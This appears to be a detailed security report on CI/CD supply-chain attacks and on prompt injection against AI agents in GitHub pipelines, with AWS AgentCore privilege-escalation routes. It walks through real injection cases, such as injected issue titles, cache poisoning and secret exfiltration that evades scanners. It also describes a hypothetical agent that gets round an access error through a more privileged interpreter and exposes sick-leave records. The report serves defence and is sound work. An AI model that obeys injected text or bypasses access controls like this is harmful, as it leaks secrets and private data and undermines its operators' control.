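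StepSecurity and BoostSecurity give different dates for the token theft. According to StepSecurity's Sharma, hackerbot-claw's pull request triggered the workflow at 03:28 UTC on 28 February. Nineteen minutes later, somebody used the stolen token to push a commit to Trivy. BoostSecurity found an earlier pull request, from an account called MegaGame10418, that ran similar code in the same workflow shortly after midnight on 27 February, about five hours before hackerbot-claw's first known attack. The attacker closed that pull request 17 seconds after pushing the code, and BoostSecurity thinks the attacker most likely had the token within minutes.

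Both runs could have exposed the token, so the two reports disagree only about which came first. BoostSecurity's date is better supported because Sharma's article doesn't mention the earlier pull request. After checking Aqua's audit logs, a Trivy maintainer concluded that the same attacker was probably behind both accounts.

The attacker used the token to make the Trivy repository private, rename it and replace it with an empty one. They also deleted years of releases and published a suspicious version of Trivy's code editor extension.

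### The incomplete rotation

Aqua removed the vulnerable workflow and *rotated* (replaced) its credentials, but the attacker got back in. Aqua explains in its GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), that it hadn't revoked all the old credentials at the same time. The rotation took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets.

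Akamai instead reports that the attacker reused the token stolen three weeks earlier. That is hard to reconcile with evidence in Proulx's article. Six scheduled jobs that depended on aqua-bot's token failed in a row between 28 February and 1 March, then worked again, as they would if Aqua had replaced the token and then updated the jobs. Proulx first reported that Aqua never replaced the token, but corrected the article after another researcher pointed out the failures.

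Aqua's explanation is therefore more plausible, but Aqua presents it only as a possibility. Proulx also found that Aqua hadn't replaced the key it uses to sign some Trivy packages.

### The altered releases of 19 March

On 19 March the attacker used aqua-bot in two ways. First, they created a tag for a new version of Trivy, which started the release pipeline. The tag pointed to a commit with an altered workflow file, as in direct poisoning. The workflow downloaded malicious source code, built it and published the result as Trivy 0.69.4. The malicious code was never on Trivy's main branch, so a reviewer who looked there would have found nothing, and Homebrew, a package manager that builds Trivy from its source files, distributed a clean copy.

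The attacker also changed older releases of trivy-action, an *action* (a packaged step that other projects can include in their workflows). A workflow usually refers to an action by a version tag, and anyone with write access to the action's repository can move that tag to a different commit. The attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious commits, and did the same to all seven tags of a related action, setup-trivy.

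More than 10,000 workflows referred to trivy-action. If one of them ran while the tag it used was altered, it ran the attacker's code, even though nobody had changed that project's repository. The code searched the runner's memory and more than 50 file locations for credentials, then ran the normal scan. Aqua took about 12 hours to remove the malicious versions of trivy-action and about 4 hours to remove those of setup-trivy.

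The attacker couldn't move the remaining trivy-action tag because Aqua had turned on a GitHub feature that locks releases, starting with that version. Workflows that referred to trivy-action by a specific commit instead of a tag were also safe, unless the commit was from before April 2025. Those older commits loaded setup-trivy by tag, so workflows using them could still get malicious code.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reported on 1 April that there was no sign the attack had affected the company's commercial products.

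### LiteLLM and Telnyx

The attacker then used other projects' credentials to gain access to their releases. In its *Incident Report* (2026), PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages, attributes malicious releases of LiteLLM and Telnyx to an API token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM is a Python package for connecting software to different AI models, and Telnyx is one for telephone services. When installed, the malicious releases ran code that stole credentials from the machine.

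The LiteLLM releases came out on 24 March and the Telnyx releases on 27 March. Datadog Security Labs advises anyone who installed one of them to treat every credential on that machine as stolen.

In the notation for effective authority, the arrows lead from a stranger to aqua-bot, then to the pipelines that ran the altered action, then to whoever could publish LiteLLM and Telnyx, and then to everyone who installed those releases. The stranger began with no permissions on any of these systems. LiteLLM's maintainers could not have found the first arrow by checking their own repository, because it depended on a workflow in Trivy's.

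Both projects have since adopted Trusted Publishing, which replaces the stored PyPI token with temporary credentials. But someone who can change what the pipeline builds may still be able to publish malicious code, as the attacker did with Trivy itself.

Datadog Security Labs attributes the March campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and accounts that flooded a Trivy discussion with spam also boasted in the group's name. TeamPCP's connection to hackerbot-claw is less certain. Aqua calls the March attack a continuation of February's, and the March attack probably depended on credentials taken in February. TeamPCP may have run hackerbot-claw or obtained the credentials from whoever did.

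### prt-scan

Another automated campaign began on 11 March 2026. Security researcher Charlie Eriksen publicly identified it on 2 April, after an account called ezmtebo began sending malicious pull requests. The account sent more than 475 in 26 hours. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traced the campaign back three weeks and found five earlier accounts that used the same branch names and pull request titles. The attacker opened well over 500 pull requests in total.

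The attacker searched for repositories that used pull_request_target, forked them and added a script to a file that the workflow might run. In the early waves this was a plain shell script, but by April the attacker was adapting it to each project's programming language. Wiz believes an AI model wrote these adapted versions.

Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts, of which fewer than 10% succeeded. Most successful attempts were against small hobby projects and exposed only job tokens, which soon expire. In a few cases the attacker also stole longer-lived credentials, including AWS keys. The attacker published malicious versions of at least two npm packages, both from the same maintainer.

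Much of the script could not have worked. One part tried to add a workflow that would print all the repository's secrets, but the stolen job tokens usually lacked permission to add workflows. The attacker also put code in files that the target project would never run, such as a Rust build file in a Python project.

Larger projects, including Sentry and NixOS, blocked the attacks. Wiz credits precautions such as requiring approval for new contributors, limiting who can start a workflow and running it only when certain files change. The low success rate therefore doesn't mean that the trigger is safe in projects without them, and a more skilled attacker might have got further with the same access.

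### GitHub's response

In 2021 attackers were abusing pull requests in a different way, to mine cryptocurrency on GitHub's runners. GitHub (2021) responded with its first restriction, requiring a collaborator with write access to approve workflow runs for a first-time contributor. Each approval covers only the current commit, so the contributor can't get a harmless version approved and then replace it with a malicious one.

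GitHub's guide lists this approval among the protections for pull_request, so maintainers shouldn't rely on it to protect a pull_request_target workflow. An attacker might also avoid the approval by first getting a small correction accepted.

In June 2026 GitHub changed checkout, its standard action for fetching a repository's files. Version 7 refuses to fetch a fork's code in a pull_request_target workflow unless the workflow's author turns on an option with "unsafe" in its name. The change doesn't cover code that a workflow fetches with other commands, code from unrelated repositories, or workflows started by other events, such as comments (GitHub, 2026).

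GitHub later added the protection to older versions of checkout. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* explains that workflows received it automatically if they referred to a general version tag, such as v4, but not if they referred to an exact commit. Aqua had recommended exact commits after the Trivy attack, so projects that followed this advice had to update checkout themselves.

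The most far-reaching change is a default rule that blocks pull_request_target in public repositories. GitHub first planned to enforce it on 2 November 2026, then postponed it to 2 December. Under the schedule in GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), affected workflows would run with warnings until then, except during two-hour trials on 9 and 16 November, when they would fail. In late November, the rule was still only producing warnings.

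The rule exempts private and internal repositories and GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that organisations host themselves. It also doesn't replace a project's existing policy on triggers. Maintainers who need pull_request_target can allow it generally or for particular workflow files.

The following table shows what each measure does against three kinds of attack on a public repository.

| Measure | pull_request_target workflow that runs the fork's code | pull_request_target workflow that inserts a branch name into a command | Comment-triggered workflow that runs the fork's code |
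|---|---|---|---|
| New version of checkout | Blocks it, if the workflow uses checkout to fetch the code | No effect | No effect |
| Default rule | Blocks it, unless the project allows the trigger | Blocks it, unless the project allows the trigger | No effect |
| Passing text in environment variables | No effect | Blocks it | No effect |
| Read-only job token and no other secrets | Leaves little to steal | Leaves little to steal | Leaves little to steal |

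The default rule would have blocked the workflows that hackerbot-claw exploited in awesome-go, Trivy and RustPython, and the one it first attacked at Ambient Code. The rule wouldn't have protected Akri, Microsoft or Datadog, where a comment started the workflow. It would have stopped prt-scan in every project that hadn't chosen to allow the trigger.

No prominent project appears to have publicly objected to the rule, although it will break some legitimate workflows. GitHub's guide gives the example of a test coverage report that needs files from a private registry. LeMagIT's *CI/CD : GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques* (2026) warns that GitHub's new protections will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use them. The default rule depends less on adoption than the other protections do, because it also covers projects whose maintainers do nothing. But a maintainer whose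 workflow stops working may allow the trigger again without checking that the workflow is safe.

### The Python Software Foundation

The Python Software Foundation, which oversees the psf, python and pypi organisations on GitHub, went further than GitHub's default. Fiedler and Larson, who work on security at the foundation, have been removing dangerous triggers, including pull_request_target and issue_comment, from the organisations' repositories. They then set a policy that blocks these triggers across a whole organisation, so a developer can't add one back to a repository by editing a workflow file.

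Fiedler and Larson recommend running such a policy first in the mode that only reports what it would block, then fixing the affected workflows, and then enforcing it. Organisations on GitHub's paid Team and Enterprise plans can cover all their repositories with one policy, while those on the free plan have to set it for each repository.

They don't blame the maintainers of exploited projects, because the triggers look harmless and a single line can make a workflow unsafe. Even the PSF needed time to replace these triggers. On 18 November 2026, Larson was still moving a few repositories in the python organisation to safer ones before turning on the policy there.

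## AI agents that read strangers' text inside a pipeline

When hackerbot-claw attacked Ambient Code's platform, it tried to take over an AI code reviewer by writing instructions for it. The reviewer refused, but researchers got several widely used agents to follow similar instructions between December 2025 and November 2026. An attacker probably also used this method to steal the credential needed to publish a tampered release of Cline, an AI coding tool.

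### What the agent holds

Open-source maintainers run AI agents in their pipelines because they receive more issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests than they can handle. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* lists typical tasks: sorting and labeling new issues (*triage*), summarizing long threads, answering questions and suggesting fixes. Other agents review pull requests or write code.

An agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the program that sends text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. In a CI pipeline, the harness runs as a step in an ordinary job, which gives it:

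- a key for the model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI
- a repository token, so that it can read issues and post replies
- tools, for example to run shell commands, read files, fetch web pages or edit issues.

The job may also hold cloud credentials or publishing tokens that the agent doesn't need.

### An issue as the program

Suppose the delivery company adds an agent to parcels to label new issues. The workflow copies each issue's title and text into a prompt, after the company's instructions. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, so a stranger can use one to tell the agent to do something else. The model receives everything as one stretch of text and can't reliably distinguish the company's instructions from the stranger's. If it follows the stranger's instructions, the harness carries out the resulting actions with the company's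 credentials.

The stranger doesn't have to change a file in the repository, or even send any code. Passing the issue's title in an environment variable doesn't protect the agent, because the model still reads the title.

Daelman, of the security company Aikido, showed this in December 2025 with the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The repository's triage agent held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a job token that could change code, issues and pull requests. It was set up to use only four commands, for printing text and viewing, editing and commenting on issues.

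Daelman's test issue described a broken login button and then gave extra instructions. The agent replaced the issue's text with the Gemini key and the job token, where any visitor could have read them. Exposing these secrets took only an issue edit, which is a normal part of triage. Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

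Aikido found the same pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies, though it had confirmed a working attack for only some of the workflows. Unlike Google's triage workflow, many agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action, normally run only when someone with write access triggers them. But most people who report bugs don't have write access, so maintainers who want an agent to triage every issue turn this check off.

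### Cline: from an issue title to a published package

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a triage agent based on the Claude Code action. Anyone could trigger it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. *Clinejection*, by the researcher Adnan Khan, describes how a stranger could use the agent to compromise Cline's releases, although, as Willison notes, the triage job had no access to the publishing secrets. Its token was restricted, and the only secret directly exposed was the Anthropic key.

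The connection was GitHub's *cache*, where jobs save downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse. Any workflow running on the default branch can write to that branch's cache, and Cline's nightly release job loaded packages from it.

1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that looks like an error message and tells the agent to install a package.
2. The agent installs it, which runs the attacker's installation script in the triage job.
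3. The script can't overwrite existing cache entries. It fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the old entries to save space, then stores altered packages under their names.
4. The nightly release job loads the altered packages and runs the attacker's code, which can read the publishing tokens.

The nightly tokens could also publish Cline's ordinary releases, because two of the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single product, and on npm Cline used one package for both kinds of release. In the notation for effective authority, one arrow leads from the stranger to the triage job and a second from the triage job to the release job. Someone who reviewed only the triage job's permissions would have missed the second arrow.

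Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and the agent ran the script every time. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply despite sending several messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day, stopped using the cache in its release jobs and began replacing its credentials.

However, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but a new installation script also installed OpenClaw, the AI agent that BoostSecurity later linked to hackerbot-claw. Cline withdrew the release after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines (grith.ai)* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but fewer people may have been affected because automated systems also download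 packages. Cline then replaced the stored npm token with temporary credentials, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*.

Cline confirmed the token theft but did not confirm how the thief got in, at least in the messages Khan published. Khan found failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February that looked like cache tampering, and considered the triage agent the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an article on the incident, goes further and says the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan published the flaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection.

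### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, described attacks on agents from three companies. Guan named the method "Comment and Control" because the attacker uses GitHub both to send instructions and to collect secrets. The article, which ThreatCluster republished as *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), reports demonstrations but no attacks on real projects.

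| Agent | Where the attacker wrote the instructions | What the agent exposed, and where | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | The Anthropic key and job token, in a comment | Blocked one command, added warnings to the documentation and paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | An issue's title and comments | The Gemini key, in a comment | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
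| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, in a file in a pull request | Closed the report, later reopened it and paid $500 |

The first attack works only where the job that reviews a stranger's pull request has access to secrets, for instance because it uses pull_request_target. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity but said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its fix blocked a command that lists running programs and their environment variables, but Guan points out that an attacker can get the same information with a different command.

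Copilot was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections around the model, but none of them stopped the attack. The first removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, but the shell could still read them from other programs on the same machine. The second scanned the agent's commits for secrets. Encoding the credentials hid them from the scanner, just as encoding hid Gheist's stolen secrets from GitHub's log filter. The third was a firewall that limited which sites the agent could contact. It had to allow connections to GitHub, so the agent could push the encoded file into a pull request.

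A stranger couldn't start Copilot directly. A maintainer had to assign the issue to it, but GitHub's normal view didn't show the hidden text, so the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request for help with debugging. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of Copilot's design and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

### Checking who starts the agent

The Claude Code action checks at launch that the person starting the agent has write access. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found two ways around this check (*Poisoning Claude Code*, 2026) and reported them to Anthropic in January, before the attack on Cline.

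The first used a GitHub App, an identity for software that developers can connect to their repositories. Anthropic's check let every App through, on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. But anyone can create an App, install it only on their own repository, and use it to open an issue in any public repository. In one of the action's two modes, nothing else stopped such an issue from starting the agent.

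RyotaK examined Anthropic's triage workflow for the Claude Code repository. An issue written to look like a failed read could get the agent to collect the job's environment variables and write them into the issue. These variables included a credential that lets a job prove to outside services which repository it is running for. An attacker could use that credential to get a token from Anthropic's server that allowed changes to the repository's code and workflow files.

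The Claude Code action's own repository had a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that used it, much as the Trivy attacker did with trivy-action. Anthropic fixed the check four days after RyotaK's report.

The second way needed two workflows. The first was a triage workflow that accepted issues from anyone, like one of the examples Anthropic gave its users. Its agent published a summary of its work, and an attacker could get the agent to include the job token, which could edit issues. The attacker then waited for a trusted developer to mention Claude in an issue, and used the token to edit the text before the second workflow's agent read it. The check passed because the developer had write access, so the second agent read the attacker's instructions while it had access to the more powerful token.

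Anthropic made the action ignore text edited after the trigger. It also turned off the public summary by default, limited one of the agent's commands to stop it sending data out, and removed secrets from the environment of programs the agent starts. Anthropic completed the fixes in version 1.0.94 of the action and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

### A tool outside the sandbox

Removing secrets from the programs that the agent starts didn't protect the agent's own process, which still needed the model key. Microsoft published an attack on this gap in June 2026. Claude Code ran shell commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment without the job's secrets, but its file-reading tool ran inside the agent's own process and could open a system file listing that process's environment variables.

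In Microsoft's laboratory test, the instructions described the task as a compliance review and told the agent to leave out the first few characters of the key. The model might otherwise have refused to print something that looked like a credential, and GitHub's secret scanner didn't recognize the shortened value. The attacker already knew the missing characters, because all such keys begin the same way.

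Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April. On 5 May Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, which stops the reading tool from opening several sensitive system files.

Microsoft began this research after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several companies. In one, a stranger opened an issue requesting "diagnostic telemetry", with step-by-step instructions for an agent to add an invisible element to a documentation page. The agent did so and opened a pull request. If someone had merged it, the page could have stolen its visitors' login sessions. The target was a copy of a well-known documentation project, and Microsoft believes the stranger was testing which instructions worked. The stranger didn't need to steal a secret from the pipeline, because the agent was allowed to propose the changes the stranger wanted.

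### Repeated fixes and a redesign

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Novee found the flaws in the companies' own repositories, under default settings. A stranger could start each attack by opening a single issue.

The Claude Code attack went through three rounds, which the conference notes *Elad Meged (Novee Security)* describe:

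1. Claude Code allowed some commands for Git, the program that manages repositories, after 23 checks for suspicious text. One ordinary Git option names another program to run, and it passed every check. Meged could use it to run any program and take all the workflow's secrets. Anthropic removed most shell access.
2. Claude Code still approved more than 40 read-only commands automatically. A second list kept such commands inside the project's folder, but some of them were missing from it, so the agent could read any file on the runner. It could then publish the contents in a report. Anthropic first said that this reading was outside its threat model, then closed off the report.
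3. The agent could also fetch pages from about 98 approved sites without asking. One was Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which publicly counts downloads. Meged set up 64 repositories there, one for each possible character of a secret. The agent visited the matching repository for each character in turn, and Meged read the secret from the counters.

The public vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), lists the third problem as fixed in Claude Code 2.1.163.

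Gemini CLI removed the secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but not from its parent process, where the agent could still read them. The list of permitted commands also didn't reliably limit which commands ran. An attacker could have gained write access to Google's repository. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned which inputs Gemini CLI trusts when it runs without a person present.

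OpenAI had tried to separate the stranger's text from the credentials. In its workflow for finding duplicate issues, one Codex run, which had no token, classified the issue. A second run had a token and applied the label only after an ordinary program had checked the classification. But both runs used the same folder, and Codex treats a file called AGENTS.md as instructions. The first run could write the attacker's instructions into that file, and the second would follow them. OpenAI moved the runs into separate jobs with separate copies of the files, made the sandbox read-only and protected AGENTS.md.

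No one had confirmed widespread attacks using these flaws when Novee disclosed them, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*.

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes another attack on a Codex workflow, this one in November. Worty and Madder started from the agent that labels issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. They escaped from its sandbox and read secrets from another process's memory. They then reached the release pipeline through the shared cache, a route Khan had described nine months earlier. They report gaining control over what OpenAI could publish as its official Codex package on npm, which has millions of downloads a month. The attack was a demonstration, and OpenAI agreed to its publication.

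| Arrangement | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent open to everyone | The maintainers, but a stranger can add instructions | The maintainers, in the workflow file | The stranger, by opening an issue | Anyone who can read what the agent posts, or anyone it sends data to |
| Copilot with hidden instructions | A maintainer, but the stranger can add instructions | GitHub and the maintainers, who set up the agent | The maintainer, by assigning the issue | Anyone who can read the pull request |
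| Trusted developer's issue that an attacker edits | The developer, but the attacker can replace the text | The maintainers, in the workflow file | The developer, by mentioning Claude | Anyone who can read what the agent posts, or anyone it sends data to |
| OpenAI's two Codex runs before the fix | OpenAI, but the stranger can add instructions through AGENTS.md | OpenAI, in the workflow file | The stranger, by opening an issue | Anyone who can read what the second run posts, or anyone it sends data to |

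### Resisting injection or removing the credentials

In most of their fixes, the companies tried to make the agent harder to misuse by blocking commands, checking arguments and closing the channels through which secrets leaked. Maintainers can also state in the prompt that everything in an issue is data from an untrusted author, and limit the agent to one task. Microsoft recommends both, but only as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks.

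It helps when the model refuses malicious instructions, as the reviewer at Ambient Code did. But an attacker can open as many issues as they like and reword the instructions each time, so a model that usually refuses isn't enough to protect a publishing token. The filters around the model also have a poor record. RyotaK had reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system by June 2026, and advises against letting strangers trigger the agent at all.

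Guan attributes part of the problem to lists of forbidden commands, which are never complete, and recommends permitting only the tools an agent needs. This would have helped Cline, whose triage agent didn't need a shell, but it wouldn't have been enough in Daelman's test, where the agent used a command from a short list of permitted ones.

The alternative is to assume that a stranger will sooner or later control the agent, and to leave it with little worth stealing. Microsoft recommends the *Agents Rule of Two*, under which no agent should combine all three of these:

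- reading untrusted text
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

A triage agent has to read strangers' issues, and if it applies labels itself, it also has to make changes. Under the rule, such an agent can't have access to secrets. This is a better basis for a defense because a maintainer can check what the job can access without predicting how a model will respond to every possible issue.

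It is also harder to achieve than it sounds. The harness needs a model key, and in most of these cases the agent's tools could reach it. Microsoft advises using a separate key for each workflow and watching for unusual use, which limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. Even with a token that could only edit issues, RyotaK was able to reach a second, stronger agent. Other private data is at risk too. In *GitLost*, Levi got one of GitHub's newer agent workflows to reveal data from private repositories through a public issue.

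Removing credentials from the agent's job also isn't enough if a more privileged job later uses something the agent can change. Cline's triage job held no publishing token, and OpenAI's first Codex run held no token at all. Attackers went through a cache in Cline's case and a shared folder in OpenAI's. Khan recommends that release jobs never load packages from a shared cache, even if that makes them a few minutes slower, and that projects publish nightly versions under a separate name with separate credentials.

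The delivery company should first limit the credentials of the labeling agent in parcels. If the agent's job has the registry token, one successful injection could let a stranger publish packages that the company's other software installs. If the job lacks that token and shares no cache or folder with the release jobs, the stranger could still run up charges on the model key and tamper with issues. Filters and a careful prompt would then make those smaller losses less likely.

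## AI agents that can launch work under another identity

An agent in a CI pipeline can misuse its own job's credentials when a stranger's text misleads it. An agent can also gain authority without being misled, by creating work that a more privileged executor runs.

Suppose the delivery company has an agent that answers staff questions about late parcels. Its own role can read the depots' scanning records and nothing else. It could still gain more authority in any of these ways:

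- If it may deploy cloud functions and pass them a role (iam:PassRole), its code runs with that role's permissions.
- If it may call a *code interpreter*, a service that runs whatever code an agent sends, and the interpreter has its own role, its code runs with the interpreter's role.
- If it may push commits to a repository, its code may run in a pipeline that holds secrets.

An administrator may have good reasons to allow any of these. Agents often write code to analyse data and need somewhere to run it, and a coding agent has to push its changes somewhere.

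### An agent blocked on a task

A manager asks an AI agent why deliveries in one town were late last week. The answer is in a table of drivers' shifts that the agent's role can't read, so its query fails with an access error. The agent also has a code interpreter for drawing charts, which another team set up with a role that can read the whole database. The agent runs the same query in the interpreter, gets the shift records and answers the question.

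The agent doesn't need any goal beyond answering the manager. It can't tell from an access error whether an administrator meant to keep it out or just forgot a permission, and many people would also try the other tool. Every permission check was correct, since the agent was allowed to call the interpreter and the interpreter was allowed to read the shift table. But the company had kept the table from the agent because the table records sick leave, and the manager may now be reading about a driver's illness.

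Defences against prompt injection don't help much, because there is no malicious text to find and the query looks ordinary. Telling the agent never to work around an access error might prevent this case, but only if the agent recognises that using the interpreter is a workaround.

### Code interpreters in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running AI agents. Its default code interpreter has no AWS credentials, so an agent gains no permissions by running code there. Customers can also create custom interpreters and attach a role, for example to let the code read files from S3.

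In 2025, Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* drew attention to what happens when an agent calls a custom interpreter:

1. An administrator creates the interpreter and attaches a role. AWS checks that the administrator may pass that role.
2. The agent sends code to the interpreter. AWS checks that the agent may invoke it.
3. AgentCore runs the code in a small virtual machine that has temporary credentials for the interpreter's role, not the agent's.
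4. The code uses those credentials to call other AWS services, and the agent receives the output.

The caller doesn't have to be an AI agent. Any identity in the account with the right permissions can send code to the interpreter.

Permission to invoke an interpreter is more powerful than permission to invoke a Lambda function, because an interpreter's caller also supplies the code rather than only starting code that somebody else wrote. In the notation for effective authority, an arrow runs from every permitted caller to the interpreter's role. Sonrai Security calls this "effectively an unlogged (by default) role assumption".

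An interpreter's creator can choose a network setting called Sandbox. Sonrai found that under this setting, the code's requests to many AWS services failed, but several S3 operations still worked, so an agent could still use the role to reach stored files. Unit 42 also found a way around the sandbox using DNS, which programs use to look up internet addresses.

### The starter toolkit's default role

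AWS offers a starter toolkit that deploys an agent with a few commands. It can create everything the agent needs, including its execution role. In 2026 Unit 42 reported that this automatically created role covered other AgentCore resources in the account as well as the agent's own. An agent with the role could:

- run code in every code interpreter
- start every other agent
- read and change other agents' memories, which include their conversations with users
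- download any container image, even for unrelated software.

An agent needed the identifier of another agent's memory to reach it, and that identifier is hard to guess. Unit 42 found the identifier in a file inside the other agent's container image, which the default role allowed any agent to download.

Suppose an account has 6 agents deployed this way and 4 custom interpreters. Each agent can run code in all 4 interpreters, so there are 24 arrows from agents to interpreter roles. If each agent needs only one interpreter, 6 arrows would be enough. If one of the interpreters has access to customer records, all 6 agents have that access too.

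The agents can also start one another, which adds 30 possible connections. A cautious analyst would count these too, although they are less certain because one agent can only send another a prompt, and the second agent's model may refuse it.

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied that the default roles don't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also updated its documentation to warn that the roles are for development and testing. The warning doesn't affect agents already deployed. If a team later puts a prototype built with the toolkit into production, the agent keeps the broad role until someone replaces that role.

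### Other routes through AgentCore

The warning also concerns only the toolkit's roles, not how AgentCore gives credentials to code. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* (2026), which includes a test from May, covers four types of resource that can run under a role:

| Resource | What it does | What a caller needs to use its role | Whether it must have a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Runs an agent | Permission to run shell commands next to the agent | Yes |
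| Harness | Runs an agent with AWS managing the agent software | The same permission | Yes |
| Code Interpreter | Runs code that callers submit | Permission to open a session and submit code | No |
| Custom Browser | Runs a web browser for an agent | Permission to open a session and control the browser | No |

In all four, AgentCore makes the role's temporary credentials available inside the virtual machine. Anyone who can run code there, or direct the browser to the right local address, can collect them.

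The permission for the first two is bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, which lets its holder run commands with full control of the virtual machine. These commands don't pass through the agent's model, so neither the model nor its safety filters can block them. If the parcel agent had this permission for a more powerful agent, it could take that agent's role without sending it a prompt. The call fails only if the runtime's owner has set up the runtime to identify callers by a type of web token instead of through IAM.

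AWS recommends withholding this permission from principals that don't need to run commands directly, but BeyondTrust notes that AWS's ready-made BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess policy includes it.

As in Lambda, a caller with iam:PassRole can create a resource and choose its role. Without that permission, the caller can use only the roles of existing resources.

### What the logs record

By default, CloudTrail records when someone creates an AgentCore resource but not when someone runs code in it. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* relies on the creation records, so it would raise an alert if the parcel agent created an interpreter with a powerful role, but not if the agent ran code in the interpreter it already had.

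Administrators can pay to log the calls too. These entries show the caller and the interpreter but not the code. To record the code, an administrator has to set up a separate log for each interpreter. BeyondTrust found that AWS offers nothing comparable for custom browsers, whose logs cover only details such as when a session took place.

A company relying on the default logs would probably not notice if an agent used an interpreter to get around an access error. Research on AgentCore also can't show how often this happens, because the researchers at Sonrai, Unit 42 and BeyondTrust chose and tested the routes themselves.

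AI systems can find and use ways to run work under a more privileged identity when someone directs them to, as Datadog's search for AWS escalation paths and the hackerbot-claw attacks showed. Neither case shows what an agent would do if it were blocked while working on an ordinary task.

### When a coding agent pushes a commit

The build job in parcels originally ran on every push and held the registry token. If a coding agent pushes a new test to a repository with this setup, the job may run that test with the token, even though the agent has no access to it. This depends on whether the agent's push starts workflows and whether a person has to approve the run first. If the agent can also edit workflow files, it can request other secrets too.

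**GitHub's Copilot cloud agent** has narrow permissions of its own. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it can work in only one repository and push to only one branch. It can't push directly to the default branch, and it receives only the secrets that someone has put in an environment made for it.

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor. When Copilot pushes a change, workflows don't run until a person with write access approves them. This was still the default in GitHub's documentation on 24 November 2026.

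Approving a workflow run for Copilot can expose more than approving one for an outside contributor. When an outsider's pull request comes from a fork, a workflow started by the ordinary trigger gets no secrets, even after approval. Copilot's branch is in the repository, so an approved run can use the repository's secrets, and the approval may be the only safeguard preventing the agent's code from reading them.

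Since March 2026, a repository administrator has been able to turn the approval off. GitHub added the option because waiting for a person slows down testing, but warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. The company may not need the option, because Copilot can run tests in its own temporary environment before it pushes. Tests that upload packages would fail there because the environment doesn't have the registry token, but most others should work.

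The person who approves a run has to review the change before the tests can run, although developers may be used to waiting for the test results first. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to be especially careful with changes to workflow files, which implies that Copilot can propose them. Reviewers of parcels also have to check the makefile, the tests and anything else the build job runs.

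Approving a workflow run is separate from approving a merge. If a repository requires reviews, the person who asked Copilot for a change can't count their own approval towards the required number. GitHub's documentation gives no such rule for workflow runs, which anyone with write access can approve. In September 2026 GitHub also let administrators authorise Copilot to approve pull requests, though this is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A company that protects its secrets by limiting them to the main branch should still require a person to approve changes to that branch.

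**Anthropic's Claude Code action** pushes commits as Anthropic's GitHub app by default, and these commits can start workflows, according to the company's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*. If the maintainers give the action the job token instead, GitHub doesn't start workflows for its commits.

Anthropic doesn't describe an approval step for the app's commits. In parcels, the build job would run Claude's new test with the registry token as soon as Claude pushed it. The person who started Claude normally has write access, but may not have read what Claude pushes. Anthropic advises maintainers whose tests don't run on Claude's commits to stop using the job token. The tests then run, but Claude's code also gets access to any secrets the test workflows use.

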